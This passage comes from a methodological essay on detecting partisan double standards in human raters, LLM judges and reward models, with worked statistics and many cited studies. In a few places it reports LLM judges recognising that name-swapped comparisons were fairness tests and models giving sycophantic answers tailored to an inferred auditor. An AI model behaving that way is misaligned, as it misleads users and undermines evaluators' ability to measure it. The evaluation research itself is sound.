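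Celniker tested this in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some rated the quality of a study's methods before learning its results, and others rated it afterwards. One study reported that the death penalty reduced murder rates, and another that trigger warnings did not reduce anxiety. People who didn't yet know the result could not favour it, so their ratings gave an impartial benchmark. In every experiment, prior beliefs affected ratings more among people who knew the result than among similar people who did not, mostly by lowering the ratings of studies with unwelcome findings. *Of preferences and priors*, a later report of the research, adds that what participants wanted to be true and what they already believed had separate effects. This is good evidence that rational inference doesn't fully explain the differences in ratings, though the participants judged scientific studies and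 not politicians' acts.

For judgments of acts, Ditto et al. rely on three earlier experiments. One is Claassen and Ensley's study of dirty campaign tricks. In the other two, people were more willing to accept a doubtful ballot mark as a valid vote if it favoured their candidate, and more likely to see a filmed protest as intimidation if they opposed its cause. The dirty tricks study is the most convincing, because participants were told what the campaign had done and judged how wrong it was. Viewers of the protest had to decide what was happening, and their beliefs about which protesters tend to threaten people could reasonably affect that decision.

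Ditto et al. also asked 401 American online workers whether results like these showed bias. More than 90% said yes for each of four kinds of result, including more lenient standards for one's own political group. The share was 98% for rating a study's methods by its conclusion and 95% for rating an essay lower because a woman wrote it. These answers can't settle what is rational, but they suggest that most users would consider an AI model unfair if it did the same.

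Ditto et al. concede that a party's endorsement can be useful evidence about an unfamiliar policy. They also have no evidence that the 16 topics in their meta-analysis, from gun control to medical marijuana, represent all political disputes. Their case for bias is much stronger when the text fully describes an act and the question is how wrong it was.

The demand for a standard of accuracy also has a partial answer. If two stories differ only in a detail that can't affect the correct answer, then scoring one 5 and the other 7 is inconsistent, whatever the correct score is. Reasoning can also be biased even when it leads to a true belief. Ditto et al. give the hypothetical example of liberals who find weak and strong studies equally persuasive as long as both support the reality of climate change.

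### What happened, what the text means and how bad the act was

Whether a partisan label is relevant depends on the question. A judge may be deciding what happened, what a text means or how bad an act was, and a single request for a rating can combine all three. A useful test of relevance is whether the label would still change the correct answer if the text stated every other relevant fact.

When the question is what happened, party can matter as it does in the Bayesian example, but its influence should shrink as the evidence about the individual improves. If the claim form had favoured intent by 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the first rater's probabilities would have been 95% and 88%, and the severity gap would have fallen from 1.4 points to about 0.4. A judge whose ratings differ by party just as much when the evidence is overwhelming is probably not reasoning from base rates.

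An author's party can also determine what a text means. "Our party has forgotten working people" is a criticism of Democrats if a Democrat says it and of Republicans if a Republican does. An AI model needs information about the author to judge whether such a post attacks Democrats. Using the author's party this way doesn't assume that one party behaves worse.

A party label rarely affects how bad an act was if the text makes clear what happened and what was intended. The exceptions are cases where party is part of the wrong. An election official who delays opening polling stations in the other party's strongholds is abusing a neutral office, and the official's party helps explain why. Changing only the official's label would have the official sabotaging their own side, so a fair comparison swaps both the official's party and the affected voters' party.

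### Power, past conduct and hypocrisy

The same words or actions sometimes have different effects depending on who says or does them. A senator who threatens to cut a prosecutor's budget is more dangerous if the senator's party controls the budget committee. In a story set in the real Senate, readers can infer from the party label which side has that power, and a reader who rates the majority's senator more harshly may be responding to that power. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by inventing a legislature and stating in both versions that the senator chairs the committee.

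Past conduct works similarly, but it matters whose conduct it is. A third offence by the same senator may deserve a harsher verdict than a first. Offences by other members of the party may be weak evidence about what this senator did, but once the text has established what the senator did, they are no reason to consider the act more serious. A judge who raises the score because "they all do it" is holding one person responsible for what others did.

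Hypocrisy is acting against one's stated principles. If one party has campaigned against private flights at public expense, its senators are more likely to have condemned them, so a judge may reasonably guess that a senator from that party who takes such a flight is the bigger hypocrite. The judge no longer needs to guess if both versions of the case say that the senator gave a speech against such flights last year. The question also has to be precise, because the speech affects how hypocritical the senator was but arguably not how serious the misuse of money was.

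Judges can also be accused of a double standard. Ditto et al. cite complaints such as "What about Obama?" or "What about Trump?", which accuse critics of ignoring the same behaviour by their own side. Such a complaint is an informal label swap. It can expose a real double standard in the critic, but it doesn't show how serious the behaviour is.

### When the parties really do differ

Suppose the first rater's beliefs are accurate, and that out of 100 ambiguous bills from each party, 40 of the Republicans' and 20 of the Democrats' are deliberate. A judge correctly flags 75% of the deliberate ones and wrongly flags 25% of the mistakes in either party. The judge flags 30 deliberate Republican bills and 15 Republican mistakes, so 67% of the accusations against Republicans are correct. It flags 15 deliberate Democratic bills and 20 Democratic mistakes, so only 43% of the accusations against Democrats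 are correct. An innocent politician has the same risk of a false accusation in either party, but an accused Democrat is more likely than an accused Republican to be innocent.

The judge can't remove this difference without creating another. To bring the Republican figure down to 43% while still wrongly flagging 25% of mistakes, it would have to catch only 28% of deliberate Republican bills instead of 75%. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes similar trade-offs between measures of fairness when groups have different base rates, and notes that they disappear if the judge makes no errors. A severity test that states the facts in the text achieves the same thing, so it avoids the dispute over how to divide errors between the parties.

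The same average score for both parties' real scandals would not prove that a judge is fair. If one party's scandals were worse, a judge that scored them equally on average would be treating similar acts differently.

### Ignoring the label or taking context into account

People who want equal treatment and people who want context taken into account often disagree about when a party label is relevant. Rozado describes individual fairness as the view that AI systems should treat everyone alike regardless of group, which supporters value for its consistency and impartiality. Under this view, a judge should give the flight the same score with either label, so there is reason to hide the label when the task doesn't need it. Group fairness, in Rozado's account, sometimes requires treating individuals differently to make outcomes more equal between groups.

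Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that ignoring group differences can produce wrong or harmful answers, depending on the context. The draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same legal answer is mistaken. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. Wang and colleagues separate questions about facts, like the one about the draft, from questions about values, because errors on the two kinds need different remedies. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter.

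This view doesn't permit different treatment for just any reason. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness (2026)* tests models on Wang and colleagues' value questions. Each dataset has 1,000 cases that call for equal treatment and 1,000 that justify a difference, so a model fails half the cases if it always treats groups alike or always distinguishes between them.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, combine the two approaches. Counterfactual invariance means that a response stays the same when an irrelevant attribute changes. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether a correct response depends on the difference, following a policy they developed with domain experts. They then trained the model to respond consistently only where the difference was irrelevant.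 They allowed superficial changes in the responses, such as a different pronoun, as long as the advice, assumptions and tone stayed similar.

The main question is who decides which facts are relevant. A partisan could write a labelling policy under which one party's misconduct always comes with aggravating context, and a judge that followed the policy would pass a test based on it. One safeguard is to require every justification to name a fact that could apply to either party. "The senator controls the committee" meets this requirement, because controlling the committee would also make a threat from the other party's senator worse. "Republicans are a threat to democracy" and "Democrats want to destroy the country" do not, because each restates the party label as a reason.

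The argument from context is also weaker for party than for religion or race in most questions about misconduct. Wang and colleagues' example about terrorism depends on a difference in harm to the target. When a senator bills the public for a flight, the senator causes the harm, and the victims are the same taxpayers whichever party the senator belongs to. Insults to politicians are a closer parallel. Falsely calling a senator a communist might damage a Democrat more than a Republican because more voters would believe it. But the researcher can check this claim about consequences or state it in the text.

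### Writing a case that separates the explanations

A test for double standards should state the facts and the intent. For the flight, both versions could say that the senator knew the trip was private, told an aide to bill the public $20,000, had never done this before and has not repaid the money. The question should ask only how serious this misuse of public money was. "What do you think of this senator?" would invite judgments about policy, character and electability, and "Was this corrupt?" might lead the judge to guess about motives again.

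Some raters may not believe what the text says about the other party's senator, or may doubt what it says about their own. Researchers can check by asking, after the severity rating, how likely it is that the senator acted deliberately. If the average answers are 95% for the Republican and 80% for the Democrat, the first rater's scores of 8 for a deliberate act and 2 otherwise would produce a gap of 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points without any double standard. That difference in belief would not fully explain a gap of two points.

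The last useful addition is to let raters say that the party label matters and explain why. This question should come after the rating, because asking about party first would reveal the purpose of the test. An explanation doesn't prove what caused a rating, but the researcher can learn from it what the text left open. If several raters write that the Republican had probably abused expenses before, they have overlooked or disbelieved the statement that this was a first offence. If they write that the Democrat's party had promised to ban such flights, the researcher can add the same promise to both versions and run the test again.

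## How do you run the test on an LLM judge or a reward model?

A label swap is easier to run on an LLM judge than on people. An LLM judge keeps no memory between separate calls, so it can score both versions of an act without the first affecting its score for the second. The researcher can then subtract one score from the other, so it doesn't matter that some acts are worse than others.

For a judge that gives scores, the basic protocol has six steps.

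1. Write a large set of acts, perhaps 200, that a politician of either party could plausibly commit. State the facts and the intent, and include minor acts as well as grave ones.
2. Attribute the acts to invented politicians, since a judge may already have a view of a famous one. Keep the name and every other detail the same in all versions. Leave out the home state, because a Republican senator from Vermont is more surprising than a Democratic one.
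3. Make a version of each act with a Democrat, one with a Republican, one with no label and one with a placebo label that shouldn't matter, such as "a senator from the eastern half of the state".
4. Send every version to the judge in a separate call with an empty context, in random order. Repeat this with several wordings of the question.
5. For each act, subtract the Republican's average score from the Democrat's.
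6. Average these differences over all the acts, and calculate the margin of error from how much they vary from act to act.

### Placebo labels and separate calls

A party label adds words to the text, and extra words can change a judge's score whatever they mean. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave LLM judges short packets of facts about machine-learning research proposals and found that irrelevant facts changed one judge's scores as strongly as relevant ones. A placebo label, such as "eastern" or "western" senator, measures this effect. Using two placebo labels is better than using one, because the difference between their scores shows how large a label effect the procedure can produce by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a similar check in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage by dividing applicants whose names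 signalled the same race and gender into made-up groups and comparing the groups.

Separate calls matter because a judge's earlier scores can influence its later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores tended to fall when the context contained prior scores. The average drop was about 0.23 points among cases away from the top of a 5-point scale. Scores from one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, hardly changed. If a judge scored the Democrat's flight first and the Republican's second in one conversation, a drop like this would look like leniency towards Republicans.

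Repeated calls to a judge may return a stored answer instead of a new one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) repeated calls to measure how consistent LLM judges were, and at first 99.8% of the repeats returned a stored copy of the earlier answer. A researcher who missed this would conclude that the judges never contradicted themselves. Anand caught the problem because the project logged an identifier for every response.

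The log should also record the date and the exact model version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the same test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total. A model called under the same name a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias, so a judge that passes the test can later fail it without any visible change.

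Even a careful team can end up comparing different cases. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions appeared to bias the models against applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but the effect fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications. The applicants with Black names in that subset had weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The same mistake could happen with party labels if some calls failed and the researcher averaged the remaining scores. Researchers can prevent this by dropping any act that is missing either version.

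### How many acts are enough?

Suppose that the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 point across acts. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of acts, so for 200 acts it is 1.0 / 14.1 ≈ 0.07. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

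smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 1.0 / √200 ≈ 0.2

Detecting an effect half as large, 0.1, takes four times as many acts, or about 800.

The sample size is the number of acts, not the number of calls, because a judge that is harsher on Republicans over flights under one wording of the question will probably be harsher under the others. With five wordings, 200 acts give 1,000 differences, but the five differences for each act largely repeat the same information. Treating all 1,000 as independent would wrongly suggest that the test could detect an effect of 0.09. Averaging them into one difference per act, or clustering by act in a regression, gives a margin of error that accounts for the repetition.

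Repeating calls reduces the noise in the judge's answers, but not the real variation in the label effect between acts. Suppose the real variation has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the noise has one of 0.8. Their squares add (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), so the total standard deviation is 1.0. Running each version four times cuts the noise part of that sum from 0.64 to 0.16. The total standard deviation is then √0.52 ≈ 0.72, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 0.12, and going lower would require new acts.

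A test with two hundred acts can establish that one LLM judge has a label effect, but that judge may not be typical of LLM judges in general. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments of AI models' answers by nine LLM judges, and showed that adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from judges disagreeing about which models are better. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models was still 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which increased the disagreement. The same algebra applies to party labels, so a general claim about LLM judges requires testing several of them.

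Comparing label effects between kinds of act also takes more data. If 100 of the acts involve money and 100 involve abuse of power, the standard error is 0.10 for each group's label effect and 0.14 for the difference between them. The smallest detectable difference is then 0.4, twice the smallest detectable overall effect. *Artificial Judgment* (Baum, 2026) may have had too little data for this kind of comparison. It used six language models to produce 240 evaluations of fictional political candidates, some of them LGBTQ, in four policy areas. LGBTQ candidates scored 0.48 points lower on electability when the topic was the economy, and the penalty didn't differ significantly in the other areas. But with an average of only 60 evaluations per area, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

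### When the test finds nothing

To conclude that the judge treats the parties equally, the researcher needs an equivalence test. A label effect that isn't statistically significant is not enough, since a test with ten acts would miss most double standards. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out an effect as large as the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

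Suppose the margin is 0.2 points and the estimated label effect is 0.05. With 200 acts, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so the researcher can claim equal treatment on average, meaning that any double standard is smaller than the margin. The result with 50 acts is also not statistically significant, but it doesn't support that claim because the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28, which extends past the margin.

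Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities in an earlier study. When models ranked job applicants, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions, which was within their margin of 0.067. For lending and triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the lack of a significant result there was inconclusive. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero, so the analysis could not reliably detect effects that small. A researcher testing party labels can do the same by adding 0.3 points to a copy of the Republican scores and running the analysis again.

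A judge can also pass because its scores barely respond to anything. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the research proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading its explanations would not have exposed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt partly fixed it, raising the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53. A test for double standards can easily check for this problem by comparing scores for acts of different severity. If a judge gives a $200,000 fraud the same score as a $2,000 one, a label effect of zero is weak evidence that the judge is fair.

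### Varying several details at random

In a conjoint version of the test, a computer draws the act, its severity, the politician's office and the party at random. A human participant can judge only a handful of profiles, but an LLM judge can score thousands. To keep the advantage of pairing, the researcher can draw everything except the party at random and then run each case with both party labels.

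A large conjoint test can show whether the label effect is bigger for some cases than others, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a judge's penalty is 0.6 points higher for a Republican than for a Democrat, and 0.8 points higher for a governor than for a senator. If these effects simply add up, a Republican governor's penalty is 1.4 points higher than a Democratic senator's. That gap is larger than either effect alone, but the judge isn't especially severe towards Republican governors. Party and office interact only if the gap differs from the sum, for example if it is 2.0 points instead of 1.4.

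In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this mistake produces false findings. They built 10,000 invented Indian personas by combining gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion, nearly all drawn independently, and had language models answer 82 questionnaire items about each one. From these answers they constructed 150 artificial datasets in which no two identities interacted. A common rule flags a combination of identities when it stands out more than each of its parts. This rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations in each dataset. Comparing each combination with the sum of its parts produced an average of 0.09 false alarms per dataset. On real answers from 13 open models, this stricter method flagged 3.0% of the combinations, and the common rule flagged 7.1%.

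Pairing also helped Rahul and colleagues detect an effect that their random sample contained too little data to show. When they changed only the identities within the same persona, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

### Why raw rewards cannot be compared across prompts

Running the label swap directly on the numbers a reward model gives to responses may produce a meaningless result because of how developers train reward models. In this version of the test, the researcher writes one prompt about a Republican senator's flight and an otherwise identical one about a Democrat's, attaches the same response to both, and compares the two rewards.

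Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r(x, a) − r(x, b), where x is the prompt and a and b are the responses. If the reward model adds a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, the constant cancels, so the predicted probabilities and the training penalty don't change. Demir and colleagues point out that nothing in this training guarantees that rewards for different prompts share a common scale. A reward model could score every response 1 point higher when the senator is a Democrat and still fit the raters' choices equally well.

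The solution is to compare two responses under each prompt. Suppose one response condemns the senator's conduct and the other excuses it, and neither mentions a party, so that the text is identical under both prompts. The reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | "Condemn" | "Excuse" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican senator | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Democratic senator | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The raw scores for "condemn" are higher for the Democrat, which seems to show that the reward model is harsher on Democrats. But the reward model also scores "excuse" higher for the Democrat, by an even larger amount. What matters is how strongly it prefers condemnation to excuse under each prompt, and the difference between those two gaps is the interaction contrast:

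contrast = [r(R, condemn) − r(R, excuse)] − [r(D, condemn) − r(D, excuse)]

The constants cancel because each reward is the sum of a part q that depends on the response and the prompt's constant c. The first bracket becomes [q(R, condemn) + c(R)] − [q(R, excuse) + c(R)], so c(R) cancels, and c(D) cancels in the second bracket in the same way. Here the contrast is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that raters would prefer the harsh response 82% of the time for the Republican and 67% of the time for the Democrat. The model is therefore harsher on the Republican, the opposite of what one would conclude from the raw "condemn" scores.

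The same calculation works for an LLM judge that picks the better of two responses. If it picks "condemn" in 82% of calls about the Republican and 67% of calls about the Democrat, the researcher can convert both shares to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the share divided by one minus the share), which gives 1.5 and 0.7 again. With either kind of judge, each act gives one contrast, and the power calculation above applies to the contrasts.

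One pair of responses isn't enough, because the "condemn" and "excuse" responses may also differ in length or style. Using several pairs by different writers reduces this problem. A reward model may also separate all responses more sharply under one prompt than the other, for reasons unrelated to leniency. To check for this, you can score a pair of responses that take the same view of the senator but differ in quality, such as a clear answer and a muddled one. If the contrast for that pair is also about 0.8, the first result is weak evidence of a double standard.

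Another option is to leave the party out of the prompt and put it in the responses. If the prompt asks for an example of misuse of public money, one response can describe a Democratic senator's flight and another a Republican's. Both rewards then contain the same constant, so they can be compared directly. However, this tests which party's misconduct the reward model scores higher as an example, and a model could favor one party's misconduct in this way while still judging the acts themselves by one standard.

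### How a bounded scale creates a false interaction

Rewards have no fixed maximum, but most rating scales do, which can create differences that don't exist in the judge's underlying assessment. Suppose a judge scores seriousness from 1 to 5 and considers every act half a point more serious when a Republican commits it. A minor act that gets 3.0 for a Democrat gets 3.5 for a Republican. A grave act that gets 4.8 for a Democrat should get 5.3 for a Republican, but the scale stops at 5, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the judge's double standard is weaker for grave acts. The same limit might partly explain why partisan differences were less consistent for the gravest crimes in Druckman and colleagues' experiments.

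The limits of the rating scale can also distort the interaction contrast. Suppose an LLM judge scores responses from 1 to 5 and gives the "condemn" response 4.8 and the "excuse" response 3.0 when the senator is a Democrat. If making the senator a Republican raises the judge's underlying rating of both responses by 0.5, the contrast should be zero. But the scale stops at 5, so the recorded scores are 5.0 and 3.5, the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.5, and the contrast is −0.3. Rounding to whole numbers can have a similar effect in the middle of the scale. A shift of 0.2 from 3.4 to 3.6 raises the recorded score from 3 to 4, but the same shift from 3.0 to 3.2 leaves it at 3.

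These distortions can cause false findings even in a careful analysis. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers in their artificial datasets to a questionnaire scale, their method reported at least one false interaction in 20% of the datasets, although they had designed it to do so in no more than 5%. The other published methods they tried reported at least one in at least 73% of the datasets.

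*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how language models reinforce one-sided emotional attachment in users, found a related problem at the bottom of the scale. It compared scores for treatment and control conversations using one LLM judge, then repeated the analysis with another. The first judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29 and the second gave them 1.21, which left less room for the treatment to raise the score. With the second judge, statistically significant comparisons fell from 128 of 160 to 78, and some effects changed sign. The two judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), so the ranking was much more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

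The simplest precaution is to score the unlabelled acts first and choose mostly those with scores near the middle of the scale. A scale from 0 to 100 also gives scores more room to differ and makes rounding matter less, as long as the judge uses the whole range.

When the data already exist, the researcher can check whether a result depends on the scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), a study of a benchmark unrelated to politics, calculated the same difference between differences on three scales: percentage points, log-odds and the share of errors removed. The result was positive on all three, but the fraction of an apparent improvement that failed to carry over to real data ranged from 60% to 80%. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), which examines how mass shootings affect attitudes to gun control, compares the probability of each answer category instead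 of the average answer. In the senator example, this would show whether the Republican label turns 2s into 3s or 4s into 5s. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that puts ratings on a log-odds scale, and adds terms for how strict each LLM rater is towards each identity group.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether scores fell only because they started near the maximum, and found that the fall persisted among lower starting scores. A researcher can run the same check on party labels by leaving out acts with scores near either end of the scale. If the label effect then disappears, the scale is a likely cause.

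### Ratings, rankings and order

A judge's verdict can also depend on the format of the question. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested how language models allocate charitable aid, using names that signalled the applicant's race and gender. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some of those groups when they ranked appeals side by side. If this pattern were general, a researcher could find opposite biases in the same judge by changing the format.

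Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in five recent models, using 40,726 requests. They changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the estimated difference between the rating and ranking results for Black applicants was close to zero (0.01), but its confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, included a reversal as large as the earlier one. They also allowed ties, and suggest that part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to rank equal applications. The reversal is not universal, but the evidence does not justify assuming that a judge cleared in one format is fair in another, so it makes sense to test the format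 that the developers use in training.

An applicant's position in the list had a clearer effect. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial difference in the rankings, though the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Anand found a stronger effect when LLM judges chose between two answers. A system's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when they came first. If a researcher always listed the Democrat first, an effect of this size would look like a partisan double standard. Running every pair in both orders cancels it on average. This is worth the extra calls, because Anand also found that judges agreed much more about which systems were better when they chose between answers than when they scored them one at a time.

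However, putting the two versions of the same act side by side does not work. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, models declared a tie every time the applications differed only in the names. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test.

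A better design for party labels compares two different acts and swaps the labels. In the first comparison, a Democrat takes the private flight and a Republican hires a relative, and in the second the parties change places. Writing s for the judge's underlying severity, the tendency to call the flight worse is

first comparison: s(flight, D) − s(relative, R)
second comparison: s(flight, R) − s(relative, D)

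Subtracting the second line from the first removes any difference in how bad the two acts are in themselves and leaves the label effect for the flight plus the label effect for hiring a relative. Using both orders takes four calls for each pair of acts. The two label effects can cancel if they have opposite signs, so each act should appear in several pairs.

### Showing, swapping and revealing labels

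Texts with a real author, such as opinion articles, have a true label that a researcher can show, hide or replace. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used five conditions to test how authorship labels affect LLM judges comparing two summaries of a document. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In the truth condition, the labels correctly attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The flip condition swapped these labels, and the placebo condition replaced them with a credible but uninformative badge. In the reveal-after condition, the judges chose under swapped labels, then saw the correct ones and could revise their choice. Most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model, so that neither summary was better.

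With an ordinary prompt, the five small open-weight judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the labels were revealed. These rates may overstate the labels' influence. The judges almost never declared a tie, so they were choosing between nearly equal texts and had little basis for keeping their first choice. The test also had no condition that asked them to reconsider without new information. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

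With true labels, any shift in verdicts went towards the summary the label favoured. In the flip condition, where the labels were swapped, almost none did. A judge that preferred anything labelled as a language model's work would have followed the label in both conditions. The placebo badge also had much the same effect as the true labels on three of the five judges. Something other than the labels' meaning may therefore have moved the verdicts, which the blind and truth conditions alone would not have shown.

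Varying the label and the real source separately can also show whether a judge is reacting to the label or to the work itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that most judges seemed to favour their own work even when it was unlabelled, but that this preference disappeared after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. Labelling the work as the judge's own or someone else's was enough to shift the scores. With opinion articles, the same design would separate a judge's reaction to a Republican byline from its reaction to a Republican's arguments.

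An invented senator has no true party, so Democratic and Republican versions replace the truth and flip conditions. The reveal-after condition is still useful. The judge scores the flight without a party label, is told the senator's party, and then scores the flight again. If the score rises more after "Republican" than after "Democrat", the party has changed the judge's assessment of an act it had already scored. However, revealing the party between the two scores makes the purpose of the test obvious.

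### Who the model thinks is asking

Even a prompt that says nothing about the user can suggest who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six language models three standard political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. When the prompt didn't describe the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 especially partisan survey questions. When the prompt began by saying the user was a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%. When it said the user was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%.

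Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already assumed the asker wanted a left-leaning answer. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no stated user, 87% with the progressive user and 19% with the conservative user. In a separate open question, 94% of the responses described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what the user wants may not reveal what drives its answers. But the shift after a one-sentence introduction is hard to explain if the questionnaires measure a fixed political position.

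The difference between the two shifts is less certain. On their main measure, which compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of survey respondents, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. A bounded scale exaggerates such ratios. A drop from 75% to 30% is three times as large as a rise from 75% to 90% in percentage points, but only about 1.8 times as large in log-odds. Törnberg and Schimmel partly attribute the difference to the limited room on the left, and note that the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (correlation 0.80). This correlation is weak support because there were only six models and each model's shift is calculated from its starting position.

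These results show sycophancy, not a double standard. A judge's guess about the asker cancels out of the label effect if it shifts both senators' scores equally, but not if the judge infers that a researcher would like a harsher verdict on Republicans. One way to check is to repeat the label swap with no stated user, with a conservative user and with a liberal user, keeping the user the same within each pair. Suppose the label effect is −0.5 with no stated user, −0.6 with the liberal and +0.1 with the conservative. The −0.5 alone would be a poor guide to how the judge behaves in preference training, where it may grade conversations in which users have revealed their politics.

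## Do human preference raters apply double standards?

No published study appears to have run a label swap on people who work as preference raters. The experiments on citizens make a double standard plausible, because raters are citizens too. But raters are paid to follow written instructions, and may judge a senator's flight more evenly at work than in a survey. The best evidence comes from people who label political texts for researchers, and from ratings of AI models' answers, though nobody varied a politician's party in those ratings.

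### How party names changed the coding of political statements

The closest experiment is in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017). It tested ten coders, people who sort texts into categories so that researchers can count them. Each coder read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and labeled each one pro-immigration, anti-immigration, or neutral or unclear. The researchers had removed the original party names and randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for…" or "We Social Democrats stand for…".

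The coefficients below come from *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), which reanalysed the human data before repeating the experiment on language models. A positive coefficient means that coders gave the same statement a more pro-immigration code with the party name than without it. The last column shows the effect on a statement that has a 50% chance of a pro-immigration code without a name.

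| Party name | Coefficient (standard error) | Chance of a pro-immigration code |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.18 (0.21) | 76% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 (0.21) | 50% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 (0.21) | 48% |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | −0.92 (0.21) | 28% |

Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had a statistically significant effect. (The published abstract reverses the direction of the Freedom Party result, but the coefficient is clearly negative.) The names of the two mainstream parties may also have had an effect. For the Social Democrats, the standard error of 0.21 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.41, so their name could have raised the odds of a more favourable code by as much as a half or lowered them by as much as a third.

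The experiment shows that a party name can change how a coder labels the same text, but this isn't necessarily a double standard. The coders judged what a statement meant, not how bad an act was, and an author's party can be good evidence of meaning. The Greens and the Freedom Party are well known for opposite positions on immigration, so a coder could reasonably guess that "modern and objective" means something different from each. Ten coders are also too few to show whether people read their own party's statements more kindly.

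Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders relied on party names as a shortcut when a statement was ambiguous. The statistical support for this is limited, because in their online appendix the effect of a party name on the model's underlying scale did not differ significantly between ambiguous and clear statements. But the same shift on that scale changes more codes when a statement is ambiguous. For example, the Greens' name would raise a 50% chance of a pro-immigration code to 76%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

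### Raters from different parties disagree

*Whose truth is it anyway*, an experiment in the Netherlands with a close replication in the United States, found that annotators' ideology and political knowledge could also interfere with how they judged political stances.

Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, measured disagreement between parties directly. They took 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.477 between Democrats and independents, 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.396 between Republicans and independents.

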